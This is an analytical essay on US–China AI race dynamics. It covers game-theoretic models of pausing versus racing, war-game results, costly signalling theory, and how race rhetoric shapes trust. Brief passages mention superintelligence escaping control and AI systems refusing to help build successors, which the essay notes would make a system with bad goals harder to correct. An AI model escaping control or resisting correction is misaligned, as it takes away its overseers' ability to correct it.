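An earlier model, published by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), offers less hope of a pause. Roussel and colleagues say it was the first to set out mathematically how competing developers neglect safety to get ahead, and that its results correspond only to Safe Harmony and Preemption. Two assumptions account for much of the difference. The earlier model lets developers choose any level of safety, while Roussel and colleagues allow only a pause or a race. It also does not let the cost of catastrophe exceed the value of winning. That limit alone would rule out a pause in the example of two equal states above, where the cost has to reach 1.6. The possibility of a stable pause can therefore depend on whether a government could regard losing control as worse than winning is good. It seems clear that it could if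 losing control might mean extinction.

Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic than Roussel and colleagues, mainly because they treat the two states as alike. Their analysis has no trailing state with little to lose, so nothing like Subversion can arise. They accept the racing advocates' premise that superintelligence would give its first builder a decisive military advantage, but argue that this would tempt a rival to attack first. They also argue that strong security would not solve the problem. If China could steal the work, the American lead would disappear, and if the work were secure, China would have more reason to attack. A system able to defeat any army would also be disastrous if it escaped control. Even under control, it would give a few people in the winning country enough power to end democracy there.

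Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also arrive at a trust dilemma, but partly by doubting that the advantage would be decisive. The two arguments cannot simply be combined. If being first brings only a modest advantage, racing alone is less attractive, but a rival also has less reason to start a war over it. If the advantage is decisive, war is more likely, but so is the outcome Washington fears most, domination by a China that got there first. An opponent of racing therefore has to assume one level of advantage and apply it to all four payoffs.

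The models also differ on whether rivals should know each other's strength. As Roussel and colleagues describe it, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model implies that knowing too much about a rival's progress makes a catastrophe more likely. For example, a laboratory that knew its competitor was a week behind would realise that skipping a week of tests could decide the race. Roussel and colleagues expect, though they have not modelled it, that a pause would be easier if neither side knew exactly who was ahead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also studied uncertainty and information in a 2024 article on international technology races, but Roussel and colleagues cite it for two other points, that cutting corners is most tempting near parity and that a smaller prize makes restraint easier.

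Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, worry that uncertainty about which country is stronger could lead to war. Governments cannot count AI as they count missiles or aircraft, and tests of its capabilities are imprecise, so two governments might each conclude that they were stronger and go to war expecting to win. Whether uncertainty encourages restraint depends on how governments respond to it. A government that admits it may be behind or ahead has less reason to gamble on a sprint, while one that resolves every doubt in its own favour is more dangerous when the facts are unclear. An agreement to pause mostly needs information about whether the rival has stopped, rather than about who is ahead.

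These papers are not entirely independent of one another. Leonard Dung is an author of three of them, and all three favour cooperation.

### What happened when people played the race

Game theorists assume that players work out their best move. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what people did in 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game, between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams, usually of two or three people, played the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. On every turn, each team chose up to two policy actions and decided what AI research to do without knowing the others' choices, and it could keep its moves secret. A facilitator then decided what happened, sometimes by rolling dice, as the game moved towards the creation of transformative AI.

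Good endings almost always required rivals to coordinate, but only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. After an agreement, the facilitator could make cheating easier or harder depending on how much effort the players had put into verification, then ask each party in secret whether it would comply. Usually at least one team with large research resources cheated. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. No team delayed releasing transformative AI because of safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game.

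The cheating fits a trust dilemma as well as a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, a player who wants the agreement to last will still break it if he expects the others to, and the paper does not record what the players expected. The rules may also have encouraged cheating. Teams had their own conditions for victory, and the facilitators describe the game as implicitly zero-sum. A team that cheated on the last turn also faced no later punishment, whereas real governments would have to live with the consequences.

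The evidence is also thin. Three facilitators who had helped to design the game drew the lessons from their own experience, and they had filled in reports for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Most findings are reported as "often" or "usually", without counts. Of the 35 sessions whose country is known, 21 were in Britain and none was in China, so the behaviour of the "Chinese" teams is weak evidence of how Beijing would behave. Many players worked on AI or were training to do so, and their refusal to delay is more striking because they knew about the dangers.

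Katzke and Futerman cite these games as evidence that a country losing the race might attack. At most, the games show that well-informed people find such an attack a natural move when the rules allow it, but not how often a real government would take the risk.

### Payoffs as governments see them

All these models require a number for how bad losing control would be, but governments can act only on their own judgement of it. Roussel and colleagues accept this and argue that the perceived harm has been rising, citing warnings from scientists, Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI safety and the AI safety institutes that several governments created soon afterwards. Most of their evidence comes from the United States and Britain, and American policy has changed since Biden left office.

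In the model, both governments also rate the danger equally. If the two equal states in the winner-takes-all race rate it differently, one may put the cost of losing control at 1 and the other at 5. The first will race whatever the other does. The second would join a mutual pause but will not pause alone, because that would require a cost above 8.9. So both race. One unworried government is enough to prevent a pause that the other wants, even if each understands the other perfectly.

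This result makes the AI dialogue more important than its modest agenda suggests. If American and Chinese officials compare tests and incidents and reach similar views of the danger, they may change what each government wants as well as what it expects of the other. The talks could also make the more worried government less interested in restraint, if the evidence convinced it that it had overestimated the danger.

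A government may take the danger seriously and still believe it can manage the risk. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which America is about to build superintelligence and is 90 per cent sure it can control it. America also believes that if it stops, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which would be just as bad for America as losing control of its own. A government that cares only about survival will go ahead, because a 10 per cent risk is better than a 20 per cent one.

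That government would have to be at least 90 per cent sure of Chinese restraint before it stopped, far more than the one ninth that Katzke and Futerman's table implies. The figures differ because the table assumes that racing against a racing rival turns out badly, whereas in the example America is about to finish first, so China's efforts make no difference once America builds. Katzke and Futerman would reply that China might attack before America finished, which would make going ahead riskier and so lower the trust required. But a government confident enough to be on the verge of building superintelligence may also be confident that nobody would dare to attack.

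The example suggests that a state that is about to win and wants above all to survive should hold back only if it is at least as sure that its rival will hold back as it is that it would survive winning. A government that is 90 per cent sure it can control the technology needs to be 90 per cent sure of its rival's restraint, while one that is 60 per cent sure needs only 60 per cent. By making governments less sure of their control, incidents like the Hugging Face break-in could therefore make an agreement easier to reach, even if they did not improve trust between Washington and Beijing.

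## How a rival's intentions become believable

A government that will hold back only if its rival does the same has to judge what the rival intends, and the rival's own statements are a poor guide. If China intended to keep to a joint pause, its officials would promise not to use the pause to catch up. They would make the same promise if China planned to go on training models in secret, because that plan would fail unless the United States paused.

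Political scientists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether it is true or false. Most public assurances about AI, including the promise that it will benefit everyone, begin as cheap talk. A costly signal is a statement or act with downsides that a sincere state will accept and an insincere one will not. States use costly signals for reassurance, which means convincing a rival that they do not intend to exploit its restraint.

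Cheap talk still has some value. Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that if American officials stress the same peaceful aims year after year, foreign governments may find those aims slightly more believable. Regular talks also let Washington find out whether other governments believe its assurances and negotiate more demanding commitments.

### When a signal works

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, worked out when costly signals can overcome mistrust. His central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are willing to take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy states are.

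In a hypothetical example, the United States is considering whether to destroy some of its AI chips in front of Chinese observers, losing 5 units of value. If it does, China will trust it and join an agreement to pause. A sincere United States values the agreement at 8, so it would gain 3 overall. A United States that plans to break the agreement expects to get only 3 from the deception, because China would soon find out, so it would lose 2 overall. China can therefore believe the United States if it destroys the chips, because only a sincere United States would do so.

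Suppose AI then improves enough that breaking the agreement for a few months might bring a decisive strategic advantage, so the deception is now worth 20. An exploitative United States would sacrifice 5 for that, so China can no longer learn anything about US intentions from the destroyed chips. Requiring a larger sacrifice would not help, because an exploitative state would accept a loss of up to 20, whereas a sincere one would stop at 8.

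In Kydd's full model, the price of the signal is the risk of being exploited. Two states deal with each other twice, and the first occasion can matter more or less than the second. Each time, both decide at once whether to cooperate or defect. Neither knows at the start whether the other is trustworthy, but each sees what the other did in the first round before the second begins. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrate the model with these payoffs:

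| Outcome | Payoff to a trustworthy state | Payoff to an exploitative state |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It exploits its partner | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| Its partner exploits it | −1 | −1 |

Trustworthy and exploitative states lose equally if their partner exploits them. But an exploitative state gains more from exploiting a cooperative partner than from cooperating with it, so it is always less willing to cooperate than a trustworthy one.

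The first round must matter enough that an exploiter would rather take what it can immediately than pretend to be trustworthy, but not so much that a trustworthy state is afraid to cooperate. With the payoffs above, if each state thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other is trustworthy, the first round in the model must matter at least two-thirds as much as the second and at most twice as much. If each thinks the chance is only one in ten, the range shrinks to between 20 and 25 per cent as much.

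Kydd concluded in a 2005 book that sincere states can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with", because at every level of trust some first steps are small enough for a sincere state to risk but too large for a cheater to take. But a very distrustful pair would have to choose a step of almost exactly the right size, and nobody can measure the importance of an AI agreement that precisely. The US–China incident channel is probably too small, since a government that planned to race would still want warnings of accidents. A full pause is surely too large. A limit on one dangerous use of AI might fall in between, if a cheater would lose something by keeping to it.

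### How players responded to signals

Yoder and Haynes tested the model with 321 players, almost all undergraduates, in a laboratory at Purdue University. Over 18 sessions, they repeatedly paired players at random and made each one trustworthy or exploitative by setting their possible earnings. In the second round, a trustworthy player earned $1 if both players cooperated, 67 cents for exploiting a partner, 33 cents if both defected and nothing if exploited by the partner. For an exploitative player, the first two amounts were swapped.

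Players knew their own type but not their partner's. They knew only the chance that their partner was trustworthy, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. The first round paid the same amounts multiplied by a number from 0.2 to 2, to show how the size of the first step affected trust. Between rounds, players guessed their partner's type and earned 50 cents for a correct guess. The experiment produced 8,046 observations.

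The signals worked in the direction Kydd predicted. When the first-round stakes were lowest, fewer than 60 per cent of the players who cooperated in that round were trustworthy. When the stakes were highest, nearly 85 per cent were, but fewer trustworthy players dared to cooperate. Two trustworthy players were therefore most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

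Pairs of trustworthy players still cooperated much less often than the model predicts. In 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and trust, the model predicts that these pairs will always end up cooperating. Across all levels of trust, they did so just over 40 per cent of the time at the level of stakes that produced the most cooperation. Even with high trust, they never cooperated more than 54 per cent of the time. With low trust, 60 to 80 per cent of these pairs failed to cooperate at intermediate stakes. The researchers had added the higher levels of trust only after trial sessions with low trust produced far less cooperation than they expected.

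Many players were so pessimistic about their partners that it lowered their own expected earnings. Trustworthy players defected 43 per cent of the time in situations where they would have done better to cooperate first, given how the others actually behaved. In one high-trust version, cooperating in the first round earned an expected 91 cents, compared with 65 for defecting. The pessimists also guessed their partner's type correctly less often, 65 per cent of the time compared with 79 per cent for those who cooperated.

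Yoder and Haynes argue that policymakers may behave more as the model predicts than students did, because they have more experience with such decisions. But policymakers could also be more cautious, since misjudging a rival could lose them a war, while students who misjudged a partner lost only a dollar or two.

### How Gorbachev reassured Washington

Kydd applied his theory to Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, when Ronald Reagan's administration believed that Moscow had repeatedly broken arms agreements. In December 1987 the two leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a class of missiles and let inspectors check that they were gone. Gorbachev had made important concessions to get it. He later moved to withdraw Soviet forces from Europe, often without asking for anything in return. On Kydd's account, these steps were convincing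 because a leader who planned to expand would not have given up so much military power.

Gorbachev had also begun to change the Soviet Union at home. In 1986 he released Andrei Sakharov, a physicist and prominent dissident, from internal exile. Exit visas for Soviet Jews rose from about 1,000 to 80,000 between 1986 and 1988. Gorbachev also allowed some private business and more open criticism of the government. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, later wrote that Sakharov's release had impressed some of Gorbachev's harshest sceptics.

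Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR* summarises an argument by the political scientist Roseanne McManus and her co-authors. They argue that domestic choices are often better than arms reductions at building trust between rivals, because they can reveal a state's intentions without leaving it open to exploitation. Releasing a dissident was less risky for Gorbachev than giving up missiles because it did not make the Soviet Union easier to attack, so he could do it while he still distrusted Reagan.

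Scholars disagree about which steps persuaded Washington. Kydd treats the INF Treaty as the first important costly signal. But American officials were already debating in April 1986 whether the Soviet Union was really changing, so Gorbachev's reforms may have helped make the treaty possible. A senior CIA analyst recalled that doubters still had a case until late 1988, after Gorbachev had pushed through political reforms and removed conservatives from high office. The reforms and the arms talks overlapped so closely that it is hard to say how much each contributed.

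Domestic policies can reassure foreign governments even when they are illiberal. After a military coup in South Korea in 1961, American officials worried that its leader, Park Chung-hee, might secretly be a communist. He won their trust partly by cracking down on communists at home. China would likewise not have to become a democracy to reassure Washington about AI. A Chinese law that imposed expensive safety duties on Chinese developers might be some evidence of restraint, because a government determined to win the race would not want to slow them down. An American law of the same kind might have a similar effect in Beijing.

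### The case for assuming the worst

Offensive realists, whose school of thought is associated with the political scientist John Mearsheimer, doubt that any such evidence is good enough. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, list some of the assumptions behind this view, including that states can never be certain of each other's intentions and that each cares above all about its own survival. Mearsheimer concludes that states will fear one another and seek as much power as they can.

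Offensive realists argue that signals cannot solve this problem because the right conditions for them almost never arise. If a state feels safe enough to make a friendly gesture, an exploiter in the same position could safely make it too. If the gesture is risky enough to deter an exploiter, a peaceful state will be too afraid to make it. Yoder and Haynes call this the "Goldilocks problem".

Kydd answers that argument with a model showing that some middle range always exists. Yoder and Haynes add that a rational government cannot ignore evidence just because it is inconclusive. Assuming the worst also does harm, because it guarantees a hostile response from a rival that might have been peaceful. But their experiment shows that many people do assume the worst, even when it costs them money. They conclude that offensive realism is wrong about what rational states must do, but may describe how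 some leaders behave. If so, the prospects for an agreement depend partly on who is in power.

A harder problem for Kydd is that governments do not always see what their rivals have done. Acemoglu and Wolitzky use "misperception" for imperfect observation of a rival's actions and "misunderstanding" for uncertainty about what the rival has observed or how far it trusts you. Suppose China halts a training run, but Washington receives a faulty intelligence report that the run is continuing and resumes its own training. Beijing does not know about the report, so it sees an unprovoked American breach and resumes too. Each side now has evidence that the other is hostile, and neither knows that the faulty report started the dispute.

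In a model where states choose only once, Kydd found that conflicts between two peaceful states should be a small share of all conflicts. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that this need not hold when states deal with each other repeatedly. If neither side knows when the other has misread it, conflict between peaceful states can be quite likely even when such errors are very rare. A single error can lead to a long or even permanent conflict. Signals about AI therefore need to be easy to see. A rival can watch a factory crush chips, but it may have no way to notice that a laboratory has cancelled an experiment.

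### Four kinds of costly signal

Scholars of international relations long distinguished only two kinds of costly signal, sunk costs and tying hands. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two more by asking when a state pays and whether the cost depends on what it does later:

| | Cost is the same whatever the state does later | Cost depends on what the state does later |
|---|---|---|
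| Paid now | Sunk costs | Reducible costs |
| Paid later | Instalment costs | Tying hands |

*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied all four to AI.

**Tying hands** means making it more damaging to break one's word later. A leader who makes a promise in public will be embarrassed if he breaks it. CSET's examples include public commitments to test AI models. The American developers promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, so their critics can hold them to that date. The 2024 commitment on nuclear decisions ties hands less, because neither government can show that the other has broken it.

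**Sunk costs** are expenses that a state pays up front and cannot get back. One of CSET's examples is large investment in AI testing facilities, and several governments have set up AI safety institutes since 2023. Such facilities are weak evidence of restraint, however, because a government in a race also wants to know how good its own models are and how far behind its rival is. CAISI has used its tests to make that comparison. CSET's other example is a requirement that developers register or license their algorithms, but a later government could repeal it.

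**Instalment costs** are expenses that a state commits to paying in future, whatever happens. Quek gives the example of an American nuclear base abroad. Building the base is a sunk cost, but the United States must then keep paying to guard and run it, which he estimates costs roughly $260 million a year. CSET's examples for AI are tools to account for the chips in data centres and continuing checks on AI systems. None of the agreements that Washington and Beijing had announced by November 2026 provides for either. A state can stop paying instalments, so Quek thinks it may need to tie its hands as well.

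**Reducible costs** are expenses that a state pays at once but can recover by keeping its word. In Quek's example, a government that builds bomb shelters pays for them now and recovers part of the cost through lower losses if it goes to war, which makes its threat to fight more believable. CSET suggests investing in AI models whose workings people can understand. The investment may recover its cost later if it makes the models safer to use, but it would also help a state that wanted reliable AI for an attack. Patell and Guest, writing more than two years later, found few precedents for using reducible costs to show restraint.

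Quek also tested the four kinds of cost in experiments. All of them made a signal more believable when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when it was low. Governments that can make only small gestures might therefore do best with ones whose cost they recover by keeping their word. It is less clear that this would hold for AI, where a government could gain far more by breaking a promise than by recovering a small cost.

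### When the prize is domination

Patell and Guest consider how the United States could reassure rivals if it were about to build AI that might give it a decisive strategic advantage. A rival might start a war if it expected the United States to use such AI to destroy it as an independent state, which they call "trampling". The United States could still build the AI but choose restraint, by which they mean a decision not to threaten a rival's survival, even with the power to do so. They argue that this would serve American interests, because war with a country such as China would be extremely damaging even if the United States won.

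Powerful AI creates a "power-shift problem". How the United States behaves today, when other countries can still resist it, may be a bad guide to how it would behave when they could not. A penalty that looks severe today may also seem trivial to a country that AI has made much richer. A second problem, the "type-shift problem", is that American intentions could change. A new president might be more aggressive, or the same president might find absolute power more tempting once it was within reach.

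Signals that rely on sunk or instalment costs do not work in these conditions, because both a peaceful and an aggressive United States would send them to avoid a war before the AI was ready. The aggressive one would gain more from avoiding that war. This reverses the condition in Kydd's result, as happened when the prize of deception rose to 20 in the invented example.

Tying hands could work if the penalty for breaking the promise, *m*, were large enough. In Patell and Guest's model, even an aggressive United States will keep its promise if *m* ≥ *V*, where *V* is what it would gain from domination. A rival would then not need to know whether American leaders were peaceful or aggressive, because both kinds would keep the promise. But public embarrassment is probably too small a penalty. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China if they thought they had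 benefited, and other countries might no longer be strong enough to punish the United States.

The type-shift problem can also be put in a formula. Let *p* be the chance that a peaceful United States turns aggressive, *L* what China would lose if the United States trampled it, and *c* what China would lose in a war to prevent this. China does at least as well by waiting as by attacking if

*p* ≤ *c* / *L*.

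In an invented example, war would do China 20 units of harm and being trampled would do it 100. China would then wait only if it put the chance of such a change at 20 per cent or less.

Patell and Guest also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make trampling very difficult or impossible. American AI systems might lack the abilities needed for it, such as designing new weapons, or might refuse to help. A rival certain of such a guarantee would have nothing to fear, but developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably. The rival would also have to be sure that no secret system existed without the guarantee. Even a system that kept to its limits might make a scientific discovery that others turned into a weapon, or help to build a successor without the limits. Each system could refuse to help build such a successor, but people would then find it harder to correct a system with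 bad goals.

### What Washington could do

Some of Patell and Guest's proposals need no technical breakthrough. They think that none would be enough alone, but that several together might be:

- Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. The government could make these rules harder to remove and audit any use of a model without them.
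- The president could appoint people with a record of restraint to senior military and political posts.
- The Defense Department could stop using the most secretive category of its special access programmes for weapons developed with AI. In that category, it can withhold information from its usual reports and brief only a few members of Congress and staff.
- Congress could require the president to consult it before any first strike, and tighten the exceptions that let him delay telling it about covert operations.

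Such laws would need careful wording to cover an attack by machines. Patell and Guest point to a 2014 bill on war powers that covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. A first strike by machines might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. The proposals could also alarm the countries they are meant to reassure, which may take a sudden rule about AI weapons as a sign that Washington expects to have them soon.

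Other proposals are much more speculative. Under an escrow arrangement, the United States would hand something valuable to a third party and forfeit it for breaking a promise. Patell and Guest suggest keeping a large number of American AI chips in a country over which Washington has little control. American companies could use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. This is a reducible cost that the United States could leave in place indefinitely. The cost would have to be very large to discourage a government that expected to dominate the world, and such a government might take the chips back by force.

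"Active shields" would be weapons that could fire only in response to an attack. They would have to make up a large part of the American arsenal, and rivals would need to be sure that nobody had removed the restriction. Either side might also try to trick the sensors. A weapon that disabled itself on entering a rival's airspace would be simpler to build, since it would only need to detect its own location.

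Automatic degradation would punish a first strike by locking or destroying important American assets, for example by cutting the power to military data centres. Patell and Guest compare it to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint of serious non-compliance unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A false alarm that disabled a country's defences could be far more dangerous than sanctions restored by mistake. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept any of these speculative mechanisms today, and do not claim that it should.

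### Why an uncertain rival is easier to reassure

All this assumes the rival is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and use it. Patell and Guest think real governments will be less sure. Beijing may not believe that AI can bring such an advantage, that the United States is on course to get it, or that an American president would use it to destroy China. It might also expect to catch up soon, in which case it would need reassurance only until then.

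These doubts reduce how much reassurance a rival needs. In the invented example above, China would go to war only if it put the risk of being trampled above 20 per cent. If China were certain that the United States would gain the advantage, Washington would have to convince it that the chance of American aggression was no more than 20 per cent. But suppose China thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 70 per cent chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 70 per cent chance that the United States would then use it. The overall risk is about 34 per cent, and China attacks. Washington would only have to bring the last figure down to 40 per cent for the overall risk to fall just below 20 per cent.

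Modest measures such as consulting Congress might therefore be worth taking, even though they could not reassure a rival already convinced that the United States meant it harm. They may also work better early on. If AI improves until few people doubt that it could bring a decisive advantage, Beijing will have more to fear despite the same measures.

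## What the promise that AI will benefit everyone can signal

China's foreign ministry spoke of "global AI for good and for all" on 28 September 2026, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Seven weeks earlier, Mark Zuckerberg had promised in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* to deliver superintelligence to everyone. Both statements were cheap talk, but such a promise might still help the US and China reach an agreement. It could make a rival less afraid of coming second, persuade it that the speaker means no harm, or prepare the speaker's own public for sharing and restraint.

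### Making second place less frightening

In the trust dilemma that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe, China should hold back if it is at least one-third sure that the United States will too. Restraint is risky partly because China gets a payoff of 0 if it holds back while the United States races. Suppose Washington promised a share of the benefits that would raise this payoff to 0.5, and Beijing believed the promise. China would then need to be only one-fifth sure of American restraint.

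An offer to benefit everyone, whatever they do, gives a rival less reason to hold back than an offer that depends on restraint, because the rival could also collect its share after racing and losing. If each country had an even chance of winning a mutual race, the unconditional promise would add 0.25 to China's payoff from that race, and China would have to be about 27 per cent sure. Such a promise might still help to prevent a war, because a country that expected a share after losing would have less reason to attack the winner.

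A losing country may care most about something other than wealth. In the role-playing games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran, trailing states that attacked the leader often did so to keep its values from becoming entrenched. The facilitators, who live in Britain and the United States, wrote that they had gradually become more accepting of a Chinese victory, especially where an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. That is only an impression from a game, but Beijing would presumably want similar protection for Communist Party rule, which new medicines and higher incomes would not provide.

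Whoever wins the race to transformative AI could safely break a promise to share the gains, so Beijing might also give little weight to a share of future wealth and much more to benefits that begin before anyone has won.

### Changing beliefs abroad and expectations at home

A leader who says that "AI will benefit everyone" reveals little about their intentions, because the promise includes no amount, date or recipient. It would be stronger evidence if the leader said it to people who did not want to hear it. An American president who told a campaign rally that China should share the gains from American AI might lose votes, but would risk very little by saying the same thing at the United Nations. Foreign governments can also compare what a leader tells different audiences, and they have little reason to believe a leader who promises to benefit humanity but tells voters at home that their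 country will dominate.

A leader's statements to his own public affect what he can do later. A leader who has described AI as a shared project can present a pause as good sense, while one who has promised to win must explain why he is letting the other side catch up. A promise to share AI's benefits could even bind a leader, but only if his supporters wanted him to keep it and would notice if he didn't.

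### How the messages sound to the other side

Beijing has been more consistent than Washington. China launched its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and in July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, with American support, on helping developing countries build up their use of AI. On 19 May 2026 foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two countries should work together so that AI serves "the common well-being of the international community", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. At a conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them developing (Asia Times, 2026).

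Americans can point to other statements by China's leaders, such as Xi's call for his country to "take the lead and win advantages in the field of artificial intelligence", quoted in Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, does not read this as a plan to win a single decisive race, since leading Chinese developers think less about human-level AI than American ones do. But an official in Washington could hear it as a bid for leadership, and Beijing's call for a stronger UN role as a way to gain it. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told agencies to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*.

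Washington talks much more openly about winning. The Action Plan said the United States was "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". On 23 July 2026, while confirming that he would discuss AI with Xi, Trump said, "Whoever wins that race is probably going to win". Joe Biden used similar language in his farewell address of January 2025, saying that "America — not China — must lead the world" in developing AI, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes.

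Scott Bessent combined both messages in an interview on 14 May 2026. He promised to spread American values through AI and announced talks on shared dangers, but called it "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead, The Daily Signal reported. In Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), three researchers in Shanghai interpreted these remarks as coming from a government that was negotiating from strength and hoped to write the world's rules. They also saw a more welcome admission that China was a peer, and thought Bessent's focus on terrorists and criminals gave both countries an acceptable way to describe a shared threat. These researchers considered the common danger a better basis for talks than any promise of common benefits.

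Bessent's mention of values could also make an offer to share less attractive. If Beijing expects American AI systems to carry American political values, it may see wide access to them as a threat to Party rule. Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong province quoted by Asia Times, was more suspicious, arguing that Washington wanted global rules that would lock other countries into permanent disadvantage.

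American companies have made the largest promises. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined its mission as ensuring that human-level AI "benefits all of humanity". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have since argued that a more democratic world depends on democracies building such AI before authoritarian states do. In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, Werner (2024) described how the laboratories' messages had shifted over the previous two years from benefits for all of humanity towards a contest that one side must lose.

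In his essay of 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg promised free AI agents for billions of people, but also called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" and supported continued export controls on chips. Some of his other proposals would still help China. He said Meta would resume publishing some of its models, which Chinese developers could presumably download, and he defended the right to train one model on another's outputs. A Chinese reader might reasonably conclude that "everyone" includes Chinese users but not Chinese competitors.

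The timing of a statement can matter as much as its wording. Anthropic published its two scenarios for 2028 on 14 May 2026, in the middle of the Beijing summit. Fudan University published a picture of the article with a caption describing it as a call to slow China's AI development. The caption left out Anthropic's reason for wanting a lead, which was to give democracies time to be careful.

### Whether race language helps to create the race

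Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that describing AI development as a race could itself be dangerous, because it could encourage developers to neglect safety and could increase the risk of conflict. They looked for ways of describing AI that would encourage collaboration instead.

In a trust dilemma, words can start a race just by changing what one side expects of the other. Suppose Beijing will hold back only if it sees at least a one-in-three chance of American restraint, and it initially puts that chance at 40 per cent. If months of American speeches about dominance lower its estimate to 30 per cent, China will race, and Washington will then see its warnings confirmed. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing likewise argues that talk of a race deepens mistrust by changing how policymakers, companies and the public in both countries understand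 the relationship.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh later made a stronger claim. In a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes, he argued that the US–China race for dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. He wrote that a race needs at least two competitors who want to win, and that the stronger versions of the story circulate almost only in the West. In his view, the actual race to human-level AI is mainly between American companies. Rendall and colleagues largely agree, and add that even if China is not racing now, it may feel forced to start if people come to believe the story. They also compare the technology industry's lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats.

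Those who spread the story often found it useful. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Biden administration officials grew worried about human-level AI after ChatGPT's release. The belief that it would arrive soon and suddenly, and give its first builder lasting dominance, became popular in Washington and merged with existing fears of China. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China, Democrat Maria Cantwell said that "we want to win against China", and Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". The threat of losing to China helped Altman's case for light rules, whether or not he believed in it.

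But some causes of the rivalry would remain even if the language changed. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves accepted that race talk reflected real shifts in strategy, including China's announced ambition to lead the world in AI. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2019) called the arms-race frame wrong and counterproductive but still described China's pursuit of military AI as aggressive. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) regretted the race narrative but concluded that, in practice, a race had long since begun. An AI system that can find flaws in a power grid's software also worries a rival, however its owner describes it.

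The claim that the race is a fiction also relies heavily on what China says in public. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* points out that Beijing's internal debates are closed, so scholars must infer its aims from official messages and successive changes to its rules. If talk of shared benefits cannot prove that China's intentions are peaceful, neither can a lack of talk about racing. China's spending and projects are better evidence of its intentions.

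Language probably matters most when governments are undecided. Gentler speeches would not stop American leaders who were determined to race regardless of what China did. But leaders who would prefer mutual restraint make it less likely when they promise to dominate, and they could stop making those promises without giving up any AI chips.

### What surveys and experiments have found

GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, tested messages about the race on Americans in 2018. As GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* explains, everyone in the experiment first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the two countries was beginning. Some people then read one of three short news articles:

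- One said that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior official of the National Security Council.
- One said that the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- One gave the same warning about war, but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then said how much they agreed with two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI even if that made the arms race worse. The second was that it should work hard to cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

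On average, people agreed weakly with both statements, and their answers to the two were almost unrelated (correlation −0.05). Only the article that quoted Musk made a clear difference, lowering agreement with military investment by 27 per cent. Hawking's appeal to common humanity changed little.

This does not show that fear persuades people better than hope. The Hawking article warned of war too, and people may have reacted differently to the two men. The experiment also could not measure the effect of race language in general, because even participants who saw no article had just read that a race was beginning.

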